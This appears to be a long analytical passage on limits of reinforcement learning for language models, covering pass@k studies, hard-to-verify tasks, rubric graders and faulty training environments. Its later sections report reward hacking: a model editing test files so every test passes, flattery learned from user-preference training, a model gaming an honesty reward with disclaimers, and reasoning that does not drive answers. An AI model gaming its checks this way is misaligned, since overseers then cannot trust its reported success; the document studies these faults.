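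Developers can also choose problems to match the model's current level. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in three rounds. At the start of each round, the model attempted every training problem 256 times. The researchers picked ten problems it rarely solved and ten it never solved, and trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to them. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty and began the next round with the improved model.

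On three mathematics tests, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell to 350, so about 38 cases went the other way. Chance alone would not produce such a lopsided result. (The counts for individual models don't all match the study's own pass@256 scores, but the totals are close.)

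The main experiment doesn't show how much RL contributed, because the method also used a teacher's solutions and no model was trained on those alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model extends the range of problems a model can solve. Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models, the same distilled model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge competition mathematics, solved only 15% of MATH500 problems at the first attempt. The test may have cut off its answers or failed to read them, in which case part of the improvement could come from learning to finish in the expected format.

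The study's results for ordinary RLVR varied widely too. RLVR raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37% but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 74% to 55%, so two teams that each tested one model could easily reach opposite conclusions.

### More reliable steps, longer solutions

RL might also create new abilities by improving old ones. If a solution has *m* steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability *q*, the whole solution succeeds with probability *q*^*m*.

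| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A model that only becomes more consistent at each step can therefore complete long solutions that it almost never completed before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with invented kinds of arithmetic that could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7, and each number is a move forwards or backwards. For example, forward "ad" (+3) and back "ef" (−33) add up to back "ec" (−30).

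The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 single operations and tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row. The trained models solved 22.6% of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%. Success rates on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. But the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had previously done well.

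This can also make further RL possible. If a model completes each step of a five-step problem 50% of the time, only 22% of groups of eight attempts contain a complete success, compared with 77% when it completes each step 70% of the time. A model that practises single steps may start to succeed on longer problems often enough to learn from them directly.

On this account, RL need not teach a model anything new about any single step. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing which outputs a model tends to produce, while leaving its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. Such a change could still let the model finish many more tasks.

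Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the model can already choose the right steps. In Wang's problems it mostly could, because each problem repeated one kind of operation. When a problem needs two different skills, practising them separately often isn't enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with RL on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that combined them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did less for combined tasks.

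A model may need to have seen some problems combined before RL can teach it to solve longer combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested RL on chains of three to five algebra problems. RL greatly improved performance on these chains if earlier imitation training had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part on its own.

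Results are better when RL itself includes combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78%, compared with 58%. These averages don't show whether the base models could have solved the same chains with many attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and produce kinds of expression they had not practised, although some deeply nested ones remained difficult.

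These experiments suggest that RL can extend a way of combining skills that a model already has to some degree, but there is less evidence that it can teach a model an entirely new one.

### How many attempts should count

Whether these results show a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts, any base model would therefore eventually write any solution, and no training method could add to the problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their base models having succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical for short mathematics problems.

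Wang and colleagues use a much looser definition of a new ability. In their example, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, and so succeeds about once in 400 attempts. After RL raises each step to 70%, it succeeds one time in six. They count this as a new ability because the untrained model would probably fail all of 128 attempts. Yue's group would agree about how the model behaves, but by their test it had the ability before training, because it would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts.

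The lower limit makes more sense for very long tasks. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time needs an average of about 38,000 attempts for one success. At a million tokens per attempt, that is 38 billion tokens. If RL raised the reliability of each step to 99%, the average would fall to about three attempts. The base model could already do the task only in the sense that a player choosing legal moves at random could already play AlphaGo's best games, which is of no use to anyone who wants the task done.

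A correct answer among many attempts is also useful only if someone can recognise it. A person who doesn't know the answer to an AIME problem can't pick it out of 1,024 attempts by looking at the answers alone. Unit tests or a proof checker automate the search, which makes a base model's wider range valuable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that extra attempts and a checker help most on problems a model rarely solves, so a model that loses the ability to solve them during RL becomes less useful for search even if its accuracy improves. A company that runs many attempts in parallel therefore has reason to watch pass@*k*, but pass@1 matters more to a customer who gets one answer.

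### From small open models to frontier systems

Almost all of these experiments used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most trained on one kind of problem for a few hundred steps. The test closest to the frontier used Magistral Medium, a reasoning model that the French company Mistral had trained purely with RLVR. Yue and colleagues, who presented the preliminary results at NeurIPS 2025, described the model as close to the frontier and reported that their conclusion still held. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the leading American models because the companies don't release the base models.

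Published scores don't settle the question either. OpenAI's large gains from GPT-4o to o3, at almost the same pretraining loss, show that RL and longer reasoning can greatly improve a model. But most benchmarks report the success rate in one attempt, and that rate would rise whether RL had added new abilities or only made existing ones reliable.

Some differences favour frontier companies. They train on many kinds of task, and they start RL from stronger base models. Their models can also use tools and respond to the results, and Yue and colleagues expect this sort of interaction to help RL find new solutions. But a company with the best model has no stronger teacher to write solutions for it, so it couldn't simply copy the curriculum study.

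Reinforcement learning (RL) may not need a teacher model to extend what the base model can do. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model to break hard problems into simpler questions, rewarding it when those questions helped a solver reach the right answer. They then used the questions as hints when training a second copy of the same starting model. Hints of this kind raised pass@*k*, which suggests the model had much of the necessary knowledge but often failed to combine it.

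None of these studies quite meets the standard that would refute Premise 3, since a base model that fails 128 or even 1,024 times might still succeed within a practical number of further attempts. But they make the premise a weaker reason to expect progress to stop. The clearest losses came from running standard RLVR for a long time on the same problems, and researchers avoided or reversed them by changing the problems, the reward for failure or the hints. Developers can make these changes without replacing existing RL.

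## Tasks that cannot be checked automatically

Nearly all experiments on whether RL extends a model's abilities used mathematics, code or puzzles, where a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Most paid work cannot be checked this way. Premise 4 of the bottleneck argument is that RL works only where success can be checked automatically. People who hold this premise usually add that little of what a model learns on such tasks carries over to tasks that cannot be checked automatically, so they expect ability on those tasks to level off at a lower standard.

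### Degrees of verifiability

A task is verifiable to the extent that someone can tell good attempts from bad ones quickly, cheaply and accurately, and would reach the same verdict if they checked again. The table places four tasks on this scale, with rough guesses of how long each takes to check.

| Task | Usual check | Time per check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step | Seconds, or hours for a huge proof | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
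| Software feature | Unit tests | Seconds to minutes | Bad documentation, or code that nobody else can maintain |
| Legal memo | A lawyer reads it | Half an hour or more | Points on which lawyers disagree |
| Choice of research direction | Someone does the research | Months or years | What the other directions would have produced |

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He argued that training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the grader can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025),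 made a similar argument and added that the model must be able to restart the task. A model can restart a programming problem but not a real negotiation.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei's example is a competition problem, which takes almost no effort to mark once someone has written an answer key. Other tasks remain hard to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people in general.

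Wei supports his law by observing that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and that almost all the popular ones are easy to check. But he notes that hard-to-check benchmarks are unlikely to become popular. AI's benchmark record therefore covers few hard-to-check tasks, so although it is good evidence that easy checking helps, it is weak evidence that AI can't learn without it.

Human grading takes too long for some kinds of training. The 200-step run by Cheng and colleagues, which was small by industry standards, needed 1.64 million graded attempts. If each attempt had been a legal memo that took a lawyer half an hour to grade, the grading would have taken 820,000 hours, or about 410 years of full-time work for one lawyer. A developer who wants a model to write better legal memos therefore needs a grading method that takes less human time, or has to rely on skills the model learns from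 other training.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is the strongest case for Wei's law. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in the second round of a test called First Proof, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

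The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. In October OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes that refutation, which also came with a Lean proof.

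Leading companies publish little about their RL, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's ability came from training against a proof checker, how much from other RL and how much from pretraining. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) summarises how two earlier systems learned to write proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean as its grader. DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and another model graded them using a rubric and had to point out specific faults. A further check looked for faults the grader had made up. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the problems of the Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

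A proof checker also helps after training, because a model can write part of a proof, run Lean, read the error message and try again for as long as the budget allows. Lean could therefore have made the Riemann proof possible even if RL had never used it. Part of the work was also hard to check. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Choosing an approach to a famous problem is more like choosing a research direction than completing a formal proof.

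### The same curve or a lower plateau

In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (Fortune, 2026), which described how much of the work of building AI had passed to AI systems. Favaro and Clark considered whether progress might stall because more computing power and data would not produce good judgement, and thought this unlikely. They wrote that every ability Anthropic could measure had followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, and that the curve had not flattened.

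Ord replied that month with his own version of premise 4. He argued that RL with automatic checks mainly improves performance on tasks that have such checks, and that performance on other tasks may level off at a lower point instead of following the same curve a little later.

Anthropic's evidence on abilities that are harder to measure consists largely of two measurements. The first is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. The second uses 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. The best model of November 2025 proposed a better step than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. As Anthropic points out, these figures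 don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

In both cases another Claude model decided what counted as success. Some of the improvement could come from newer models writing in a way that a Claude judge rates more highly. The sample of 129 is also small, so the rise from 51% to 64% is only about twice its standard error if the two results are independent.

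Anthropic recorded much larger numbers on a task with an exact check. It asks each new model to make some training code run faster without failing correctness tests. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These results don't show that the checkable skill has improved more than the others, because a speed-up and a win rate have no common unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale of ability on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, nobody can show whether two different skills are on the same curve. Researchers can still observe whether progress on a given test stops well below the level of human experts.

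The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. Anthropic thinks humans still have an advantage in research taste, which includes knowing which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. It says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can teach models this taste.

### Todd's reply and its evidence

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) calls premise 4 the most common argument he hears against imminent superintelligence. He thinks people who make this argument confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving quickly at it. He reads the evidence as showing that AI is a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks and is catching up. He allows that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

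For conceptual reasoning, he relies on a benchmark called LMCA. It contains 560 texts that take a position on a question in philosophy, decision theory or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against those positions (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). Experts rated the arguments for qualities such as strength and correctness, and the model rates the same arguments. According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Correlation ignores a constant difference, so a model that rated every argument ten points too high would not be penalized. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal model would probably score only about 85.

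LMCA makes up 60% of a wider index on which scores have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the ceiling on LMCA from about August 2027. Todd extrapolates that models will match experts in the first half of 2028. Neither forecast is precise, but there is no evidence so far of a low plateau in this area.

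Nobody can mark a model's conclusion about a disputed question in ethics, so LMCA tests how well models evaluate arguments instead. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early version, explains that it is easier to evaluate an argument in its context than the final conclusion. A model could therefore score well by recognising good objections, even if it could not think of one or reach a sound view itself. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a high score partly means agreement with Cooper. But on arguments that several people rated, they agreed with each other more closely than models agreed with them, so the ratings seem to reflect more than one person's taste.

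DTBench, another part of the same index, has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory with objectively correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Another 130 questions don't count towards the score. Epoch AI describes these as probing a model's attitudes, such as what it would choose in Newcomb's problem, which decision theorists disagree about. Models have thus nearly solved the questions with right answers, but they remain well below the maximum score on judging arguments. That is what one would expect if easy checks speed up progress, although the multiple-choice questions may simply be easier.

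Todd's evidence on research taste also depends on a proxy. In the benchmark, a model designs experiments to find the best way to do something, such as fine-tune a model for a particular task. Taste is measured by how much compute the model needs to reach a given performance, because a model with better taste picks more informative experiments and so needs less. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. But Todd's description of research taste also includes the ability to pick interesting problems, which the benchmark does not test because it supplies both the problem and the measure of success.

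A striking research result from Anthropic has the same limitation. In April 2026 the company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem about how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

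Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* warns that people choose proxy tasks because they are easy to grade, and that the restrictions that make grading easy also allow solutions that don't work elsewhere. Its example is the bar exam, which an AI can pass by memorising a huge amount of training material while still lacking skills that a practising lawyer needs.

Todd's legal evidence is closer to practice. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built a benchmark of realistic legal tasks that take many steps. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. A fairly modest improvement in meeting each requirement of a task can produce a jump like this. If a task has 30 requirements and a model must meet them all, a model that meets each one 85% of the time completes fewer than 1% of tasks, while one that meets each 94% of the time completes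 16%. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* shows the same effect on one research task given to 12 models from a three-year period. An ability that seemed to appear suddenly had improved steadily when the scoring gave credit for partial success. The earliest models' attempts were so poor that a checker would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have seemed impossible to check.

The legal results show improvement, but they don't show that RL caused it. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling unusually fast in the same months, and better pretraining could have helped with law too. So the results don't refute premise 4, which is about RL, but they weaken the conclusion that critics draw from it, because slow progress from RL on legal work matters less if the models get better at it anyway.

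Todd also cites creative writing, where the usual check is to ask readers. In blind side-by-side comparisons, readers' ratings of the best models have risen steadily, and people who took a New York Times quiz preferred AI-written text to famous authors' writing more than half the time. He adds that books with a substantial share of AI-generated text now earn about 10% of book revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. The quiz provides little evidence about whether a model can sustain a novel, and sales measure demand more directly than quality.

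METR's November tests produced less encouraging results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks to the automatically scored ones that METR had mostly used. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results agree with LMCA about how capable models are now. They don't contradict Todd's claim about how fast models improve, because designs can get better before any of them are good enough to be useful.

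### Rubrics and model graders

Todd explains this progress by saying that the standard training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. For example, developers can use RL to improve a model's legal memos by having a grader model score each one, usually with a rubric (a list of specific requirements). The rubric might award points for naming the right statute, citing only real cases and answering the best counterargument, and the total becomes the reward.

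Partial credit helps GRPO. Suppose eight memos score 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the best memo gets an advantage of +1.63 and the worst −1.63. If the grader had passed only memos with at least 8 points, all eight would have failed and the model would have learned nothing from them.

A rubric also makes graders more consistent. Ball had five people assess 500 model outputs and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 when they judged whether an answer was good medical advice, and 0.73 when they judged whether it recommended only approved drugs and warned of dangerous interactions with a patient's condition. It was 0.98 when they ran a program that tested for explicit rules and reported the result.

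Ball concludes that most requirements become objective once the context is fixed. But people who run the same program should get the same result almost every time, so the last figure mainly shows that the program is consistent. Advice can also follow every rule and still be bad for the patient. Like LMCA, a rubric replaces the question of whether work is good with an easier one.

A less accurate grader merely slows training if its errors are random. If half of a model's attempts are good, a grader that passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones gives good attempts an average advantage of +0.8. One that passes 60% and 40% gives them only +0.2. The signal is a quarter as strong while the random variation is about the same, so averaging out the noise takes roughly 16 times as many attempts. Todd is right that a worse check of this kind slows learning without preventing it, since extra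 compute can overcome the noise. But if a grader consistently favours long memos, more attempts will only teach the model to write longer ones. Only a better grader can remove such a bias, which a model in training will tend to exploit.

One way to limit the damage is to let an automatic check overrule the model grader wherever such a check exists. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice medical questions in this way. Each answer in a group of *G* was either right or wrong, and a second model scored the reasoning behind it. The algorithm ranked all correct answers above all wrong ones, used the reasoning score to order the answers within each set, and turned the ranks into advantages:

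advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (*G* − 1)

With six answers, the advantages run from +2 to −2 in steps of 0.8. If three answers are correct, they rank first, so a wrong answer can receive at most −0.4, however high its reasoning score. Ranked by the reasoning score alone, it might have received +2. Average accuracy on four medical tests was 60.0% before training, 62.7% after ordinary GRPO and 65.2% with the combined method.

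Pronesti and colleagues also report that the gains carried over to open-ended medical questions graded with a rubric. This is evidence against the claim that training on checkable questions improves a model only on checkable questions. However, the training and test questions were both medical, and the training had already included a grader for reasoning, so the two tasks were similar. Tan and colleagues tested transfer between less similar subjects and found that training on mathematics brought almost no gain in programming or science, which are also fairly easy to check. Both studies used small models and narrow training, so they don't establish how much learning transfers in a frontier model trained on thousands of kinds of task.

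Some methods do without any judgement of the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model only for the shape of its reasoning. A program grouped similar steps in the chain of thought, such as planning or calculating, and drew a network with a link wherever the model moved from one group to another. The reward was

½*C* + 1 / (1 + *L*)

where *C* measures how tightly neighbouring groups are linked and *L* is the average number of links between two groups. A chain of thought with *C* = 0.6 and *L* = 1.5 would get 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, whether its answer was right or wrong. After training on mathematics problems, the model's average accuracy on four tests rose from 64.5% to 72.2%, slightly more than the 71.7% it reached with GRPO and the correct answers. In a separate run on open-ended tasks such as writing and planning, this reward raised scores on WildBench,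 where a model does the judging, by 30% to 35%.

So RL can improve performance without an automatic check of success, at least as judged by another model. But the reward in the mathematics result contained no information about the right answer, so it must have drawn out ability the model already had rather than taught it any mathematics. Gains from similar methods on open-ended work may therefore come quickly but stop once the model performs as well as it already knows how.

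Further gains would require graders that can recognise work better than the model's current best. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate philosophical arguments, and proposes using this method to develop reward models. Expert ratings like those in LMCA could then serve as training data as well as a test. The ratings are slow to collect, but developers can use a grader trained on them to score millions of attempts.

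No such shortcut is in sight for choosing research directions, where results can take years to appear. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong writer ronbodkin (2026) modelled what happens if AI improves slowly at this kind of judgement. The model separates predicting which small experiments will work at scale, which researchers can test, from knowing whether a measured gain has real value, which is much harder to test. If both skills improve at the same fast rate, AI surpasses top human experts in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The rates are assumptions, so the dates deserve little confidence, but the comparison is useful because it shows that much slower improvement in judgement delays progress in this model by 20 months without stopping it. Premise 4 supports the conclusion that AI needs new methods only if ability on hard-to-check tasks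 levels off. Ord suggests it may, but neither LMCA nor the legal tasks show that happening so far.

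## Faulty environments and reward hacking

A program can check an answer instantly and still grade it incorrectly. A set of unit tests may leave out an important case, a task may be impossible as written, or the model may be able to edit the file that contains the tests. Premise 5 of the bottleneck argument is that RL's graders have such faults. Any large collection of tests contains some mistakes, so the premise matters only if training turns small mistakes into large ones.

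### How a rare shortcut takes over

Suppose a model is learning to repair software. In 99% of attempts it works on the code honestly, and 5% of those repairs pass the tests. In the other 1% it takes an unintended shortcut, such as overwriting the tests, and always passes. The environment is only slightly wrong as an evaluation, since it gives a success rate of 5.95% when the true rate is 4.95%.

Now use the same environment for a simple kind of training, in which the model learns to imitate its own passing attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 495 honest repairs and 100 shortcuts pass. Most of the successes are honest, but the shortcut accounts for 17% of them, so in the next round the model takes it 17% of the time instead of 1%. The effect compounds:

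| Rounds of training | Attempts that take the shortcut | Score from the grader | Attempts that really repair the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 21% | 4% |
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 1% |
| 3 | 99% | 99% | 0.06% |

The ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts grows 20-fold each round, because a shortcut is 20 times as likely to pass. The table slightly overstates the problem, because it leaves out any improvement in the model's honest repairs. But even if the pass rate of honest repairs doubled every round, reaching 40% after three rounds, shortcuts would make up 91% of attempts by then.

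GRPO takes smaller steps in the same direction. In a very large group of attempts, each shortcut would start with an advantage of about +4.0. Honest attempts would average about −0.04, because 95 out of 100 of them fail.

A shortcut that the model never tries does no harm, since training can't reinforce it. This makes faults hard to find in advance. If a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, someone who reads 100 attempts before training has a 37% chance of never seeing it. A stronger model may also find a loophole that its predecessor missed, so an environment that worked well for one model can fail with the next. Impossible tasks are especially dangerous. If honest attempts never pass, GRPO provides no learning signal until an attempt passes by cheating. If one attempt in a group of eight does so, it receives an advantage of +2.65 and the seven honest attempts receive negative advantages.

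Researchers have begun to measure these pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for working out why a trait becomes more common during RL. The aim is to help developers identify and correct the pressures that produce unwanted behaviour.

### Cheating, mistakes and unsound reasoning

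Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, whether or not the system has intentions of its own. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down. They also cite the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which an outside tester caught editing the test file so that every test passed. They attribute GPT-4o's flattery of its users partly to RL on user preferences, a case in which the faulty graders were people.

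Unlike a shortcut, an honest mistake doesn't necessarily become more common with training. For example, a model might fix one bug and accidentally break the handling of leap years. If no test covers leap years, this careless repair earns full reward, but so does a correct one, so training doesn't particularly favor the careless version. If the careless version is easier to write, however, it passes more often, and training makes it more common just as it would a shortcut, even though it isn't cheating.

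A model can also reach a correct answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. A grader that checks only the answer makes no error when it rewards this. Wen and colleagues argue that such a grader can still improve reasoning, but their argument depends on the reasoning affecting the answer. Some tasks may not need written reasoning, in which case the reward has little effect on what the model writes before its answer.

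Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), using 40 kinds of automatically graded puzzles. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary RLVR and measured its chain of thought in two ways.

Causal importance measures whether the model's answer depends on what it has written. The researchers cut the chain of thought short at each token and made the model answer immediately. If *p*ₖ is the probability it gives to its eventual answer after *k* of the *T* tokens, then

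causal importance = (1 / *T*) × the sum over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A model scores 0 if it gives its answer a probability of 90% before it starts reasoning and at every point afterwards.

Sufficiency measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers deleted the final answer wherever it appeared in the chain of thought and gave the rest to a second model, GPT-4o mini, which answered once with the original question and once without it. The chain scored 1 if the two answers matched and 0 if they didn't.

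Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests the model had effectively settled on an answer before it began to write. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then trained the model to answer the same tasks without a chain of thought. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this did about five points better on average than reasoning. On the others, reasoning did 18 points better. The chain of thought therefore went unused mainly on tasks where the model didn't need it.

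Neither measure tests whether the logic is valid. A chain with a false step could score well on both if the model relied on that step and GPT-4o mini followed it. So the results don't contradict what Wen and colleagues found on competition mathematics, where answers are hard to reach without working them out.

Both remedies that Yu and colleagues tried worked. For eight of the worst tasks, they had the model imitate solutions written by o3-mini, without the final answers, before RLVR. Without this step, sufficiency fell below 0.1 and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With 64 examples, sufficiency reached about 0.65, and the runs with more examples finished with accuracy between roughly 50% and 63%. The other remedy, adding one of the two measures to the reward, usually improved both measures and left accuracy about the same as under ordinary RLVR. A model could have earned the sufficiency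 reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained under a stricter version that removed such copies.

Rewarding clear, relevant reasoning made the model's work easier to check but did not make it more accurate. Accuracy improved with o3-mini's examples, which also showed the model how to approach the tasks. At least for small models on puzzles, then, idle reasoning seems to make answers harder to check more than it limits the model's skill.

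### The supply of sound environments

Good environments take a lot of skilled work to build. According to Patel and AJ, an environment must respond quickly, recover from crashes, keep many simultaneous attempts separate, and stop the model from exhausting the machine's resources or escaping. Tasks that involve using a computer can last for hours and run into captchas and other bot defences, which appear unpredictably and are hard to debug.

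Even a short reward formula can take a long time to get right. Google's AlphaChip, which helps lay out computer chips, was trained with a reward based on wire length, congestion and density, and engineers needed extensive experiments to decide how heavily to weight the last two. Training questions also need to be chosen carefully. One stage of RL for Alibaba's Qwen models used fewer than 4,000 pairs of questions and answers, but each question had to be new to that stage of training and as hard as possible without being too hard for the model. In mid-2025, AI companies were already hiring people with science PhDs to write such questions.

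By 2026 companies needed many more environments. Kaplan put Anthropic's total in the thousands, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his post of 4 December. The most detailed public account of environment quality is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August. By the spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software that ran them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration.

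If the mix already contained thousands of environments in April, hundreds of them were faulty. The share of training wasted may differ from 10%, because some faults merely stop the model from ever succeeding, some affect only a few attempts, and a company may use some environments much more than others. The 10% also excludes any faults that the review missed.

Automated systems now do the first round of checking. Anthropic started building monitoring tools after finding, late in training, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to reward hacking. These tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. People then decided which flags were justified, but there were too many to handle, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, which left bad environments in use for longer. Anthropic has since tightened the rules for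 dismissing a flag. It doesn't say how many of its environments AI wrote, but producing environments faster makes the problem worse unless review speeds up as well.

Review was therefore a bottleneck in the strict sense in the spring of 2026. Making more environments would have added little, because Anthropic couldn't check the ones it had. But it relieved the bottleneck with common specifications, better monitoring and repeated inspection, all ordinary engineering. That supports premise 5 but not the conclusion, unless loopholes start to appear faster than companies can close them. Anthropic warned in September that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, but it hasn't published defect rates over time, which would show whether repairs are keeping up.

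### Skill and conduct

Faulty environments can reduce a model's skill. The model learns nothing from compute spent on a broken task, and when it succeeds through a shortcut, it doesn't practice the intended skill, as in the repair example. Developers may also have to discard good training along with bad. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview to return to a point before the model had picked up two habits. It had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

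These problems did not prevent large gains. Even before the overhaul, Anthropic had trained the model that made training code run 52 times as fast. That task includes correctness tests, so the speedup is unlikely to have come mostly from tricks. Cleaner environments might have produced a better model, but progress was evidently rapid even with a defect rate of about 10%.

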